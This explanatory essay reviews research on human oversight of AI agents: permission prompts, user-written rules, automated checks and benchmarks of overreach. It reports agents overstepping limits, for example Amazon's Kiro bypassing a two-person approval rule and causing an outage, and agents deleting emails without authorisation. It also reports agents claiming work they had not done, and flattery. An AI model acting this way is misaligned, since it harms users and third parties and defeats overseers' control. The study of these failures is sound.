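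In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 reported incidents with agents and chatbots and identified 12 types of failure. Each type occurred both when users took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone. Greater autonomy affected how far the harm spread and whether anyone could stop or undo it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love to a journalist, who could close the window. In 2025 Amazon's agent Kiro, which was supposed to fix a bug, used an engineer's access rights to bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used Kiro, so for them the harm was a danger in Luhmann's sense, as the lost bookings were for people collecting rental cars.

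These incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the public databases they come from don't record how many tasks succeeded. The collection is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed about 230 in total.

### How closely users check

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of these prompts. This alone does not show that they are careless, because if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than individual commands, but they may also reject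 a safe plan because they want something else.

To measure how well people check permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so they knew which commands were dangerous. These commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

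| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added almost nothing. The testers stopped about 15 per cent of the commands the check stopped, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. A second safeguard adds little if it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

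The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. People in the flight simulation similarly became complacent within 20 minutes. But fatigue explains only a small part of the result. Shorter sessions alone would not have made the testers a reliable safeguard, because they let through about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early on.

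Anthropic, which sells the agent, ran this study itself and published it when it announced that the automated check would become the default for many users, a change that lets the agent work longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose own files are at stake. But people are usually more careful when they know that someone is evaluating them. A full comparison would also have to count how many harmless commands the testers and the automated check each blocked, since a reviewer who rejects everything would stop every dangerous command.

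Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose between the two methods and because the system may flag one kind of session more often than the other. If it flagged sessions with the automated check three times as often, such harm would be more common in those sessions overall.

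Without an automated check, there is often no check at all. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong, which can work for a mistake that develops slowly but not for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

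Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People may well check one important change more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the day, but the experiment did not test this.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid constant prompts by deciding once what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

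One group approved or rejected every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated review passed on to them, including all seven unnecessary ones. The third group first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each kind, they instructed the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

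| How permission worked | Participants | Unnecessary actions blocked | Unnecessary actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review first | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 40% | 67% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unnecessary actions than people who approved everything. The 14.5-point difference between people with their own rules and the automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

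Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they decided little in advance. They then approved most of what the assistant asked about. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. The people most opposed to an action had often banned it and so never saw the prompt, which raises the approval rate among those who did. But this does not explain the weaker protection, because the overall figure counts banned actions as blocked.

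Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, which would be a form of risk compensation, but Yan did not test this explanation. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time, counting the time spent writing them.

Some of the approvals were reasonable. All 31 participants whose rules made the assistant ask whether to call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, so they authorised the call. The 40 per cent figure therefore overstates how badly the rules failed to protect people from actions they didn't want.

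Even the people who had to approve every action in Yan's study did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described the actions in plain language, and 7 of the 18 actions were unnecessary. The testers had to find a single dangerous command among many technical prompts, much like looking for a rare target in baggage screening. Real users of a fairly reliable agent probably face a task closer to the testers'.

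### Failures that are hard to notice

Mittal and colleagues, from Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they found 4,367 posts that described a failure in how an agent carried out a task. They sorted the failures into 23 types. The most common complaints were that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4 per cent of reported failures), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0 per cent), departed from the expected course (11.5 per cent) or reported work it had not done (10.3 per cent).

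The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to each rate five of the failure types. Users tended to think that the types they considered more severe were also harder to notice. The correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Getting around security controls had the highest severity rating, 4.2 out of 5, while asking for permission unnecessarily had one of the lowest, 1.9.

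The ratings of severity and ease of noticing are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. People may consider a failure severe partly because it is hard to notice. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than did those who only thought it could happen. But people can report experiencing a failure only if they noticed it, so their answers probably make failures seem easier to notice than they are.

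Perceived risk can come mainly from the failures that are easiest to see. Only 1 of 14 participants knew of an agent exposing private information, but that doesn't mean it is rare. Memory is also a poor guide, since 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it before seeing the list of failures. The number of Reddit complaints about each type of failure was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

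To prevent future failures, participants most often proposed giving the agent better instructions. This is easy to do and may prevent misunderstandings, but PocketOS's agent also had instructions.

Security holes in code are hard to notice because the program usually works as expected until someone exploits them. In 2022 Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford University gave 47 people, many of them students, programming tasks that involved security. Those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who did not, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their requests wrote more secure code. The assistant only made suggestions, so participants could have corrected every error before using the code.

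Later results are mixed. In 2023 Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced at most about 10 per cent more critical security bugs than those without. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 language models and found a known type of security flaw in 45 per cent of their solutions. Newer models' code worked more often but was hardly any safer. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, and it did not compare the models with human programmers. The models of 2022 are long out of date, so the experiment that used them is better evidence about misplaced confidence than about how secure AI-written code is now.

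### How often agents exceed their authorisation

An agent can also do something the user never authorised and still produce a good result. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails could be archived or deleted. The agent makes its recommendations but also deletes a few promotional emails. Nothing important is lost, so a test that checks only for harm would not detect the unauthorised deletion.

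A benchmark published in October 2026 consists of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than the user had authorised. Each task specifies the user's request, the criteria for completing it and the actions the user did not authorise. The researchers ran every task with four language models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across configurations, and higher reasoning effort made no difference overall.

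Agents probably exceed their authorisation less often in ordinary tasks than the one time in five that Zhang and colleagues conclude users can expect, because the study used tasks built around situations that had already led agents astray. However, its benchmark may have missed some unauthorised actions, because it counted only those on its list. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, a user who delegated 100 tasks would have a 63 per cent chance of an agent exceeding its authorisation at least once, assuming that the tasks were independent.

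Users can't tell from a finished task whether the agent stayed within its limits. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1 per cent of the runs in which they completed the task, almost the same as the overall rate. In comparable runs, ordinary pressures in the task led to unauthorised actions more often (23.5 per cent) than malicious instructions planted by an outsider did (17.6 per cent), so protection against attackers would not be enough.

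Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, the framework and the type of task, but asking may not have caused it. The benchmark's simulated user also refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed, whereas the people in Yan's study approved between 40 and 67 per cent of the unnecessary actions. Asking may therefore prevent fewer unauthorised actions with real users, though it still lets them decide.

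### Whether people delegate less when more is at stake

Weak supervision would matter less if people used agents only where mistakes do little harm. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) observed what people do when they can choose between using an AI assistant and doing a task themselves. They gave 73 students 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Some students had only the ordinary menus and forms, some also had an AI assistant, and some had instructions to use the assistant as much as possible.

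The 50 students who had the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when they had to delete something, the same as when they only had to look something up, and 0.25 when they had to change existing data. The researchers had expected students to avoid the assistant for riskier operations, but the differences between operations were not statistically significant. About half of the variation came from differences between people, some of whom used the assistant for many tasks and others hardly at all.

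Dizon and colleagues call this result inconclusive. Message counts can't show whether students worded deletion requests more carefully or checked the results more closely. The students were also working in an application built for the study, so they would have lost nothing by deleting the wrong post.

People say the stakes affect what they would delegate to an agent. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking each about nine everyday situations. Respondents were more willing to let an agent handle communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional matters. Many wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept the final say.

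The two studies are compatible because they concern different choices. Someone may refuse to let an agent adjust their medication, but may not treat deleting a record as a separate decision once they are using an agent to tidy up a database. Crane had delegated only routine work in a test environment, which seemed to carry little risk. Choosing a low-risk task limits the damage only if the agent can't reach anything more valuable while doing it.

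Dizon and colleagues therefore recommend building confirmation steps, previews and ways to undo changes into the agent's tools, at least as strong as those for people using the menus. Railway's 48-hour delay is one such safeguard. It works if someone notices the loss within two days, even if nobody recognised the command as dangerous beforehand. But it doesn't protect against a payment or a leak of private information, which nobody can reliably undo.
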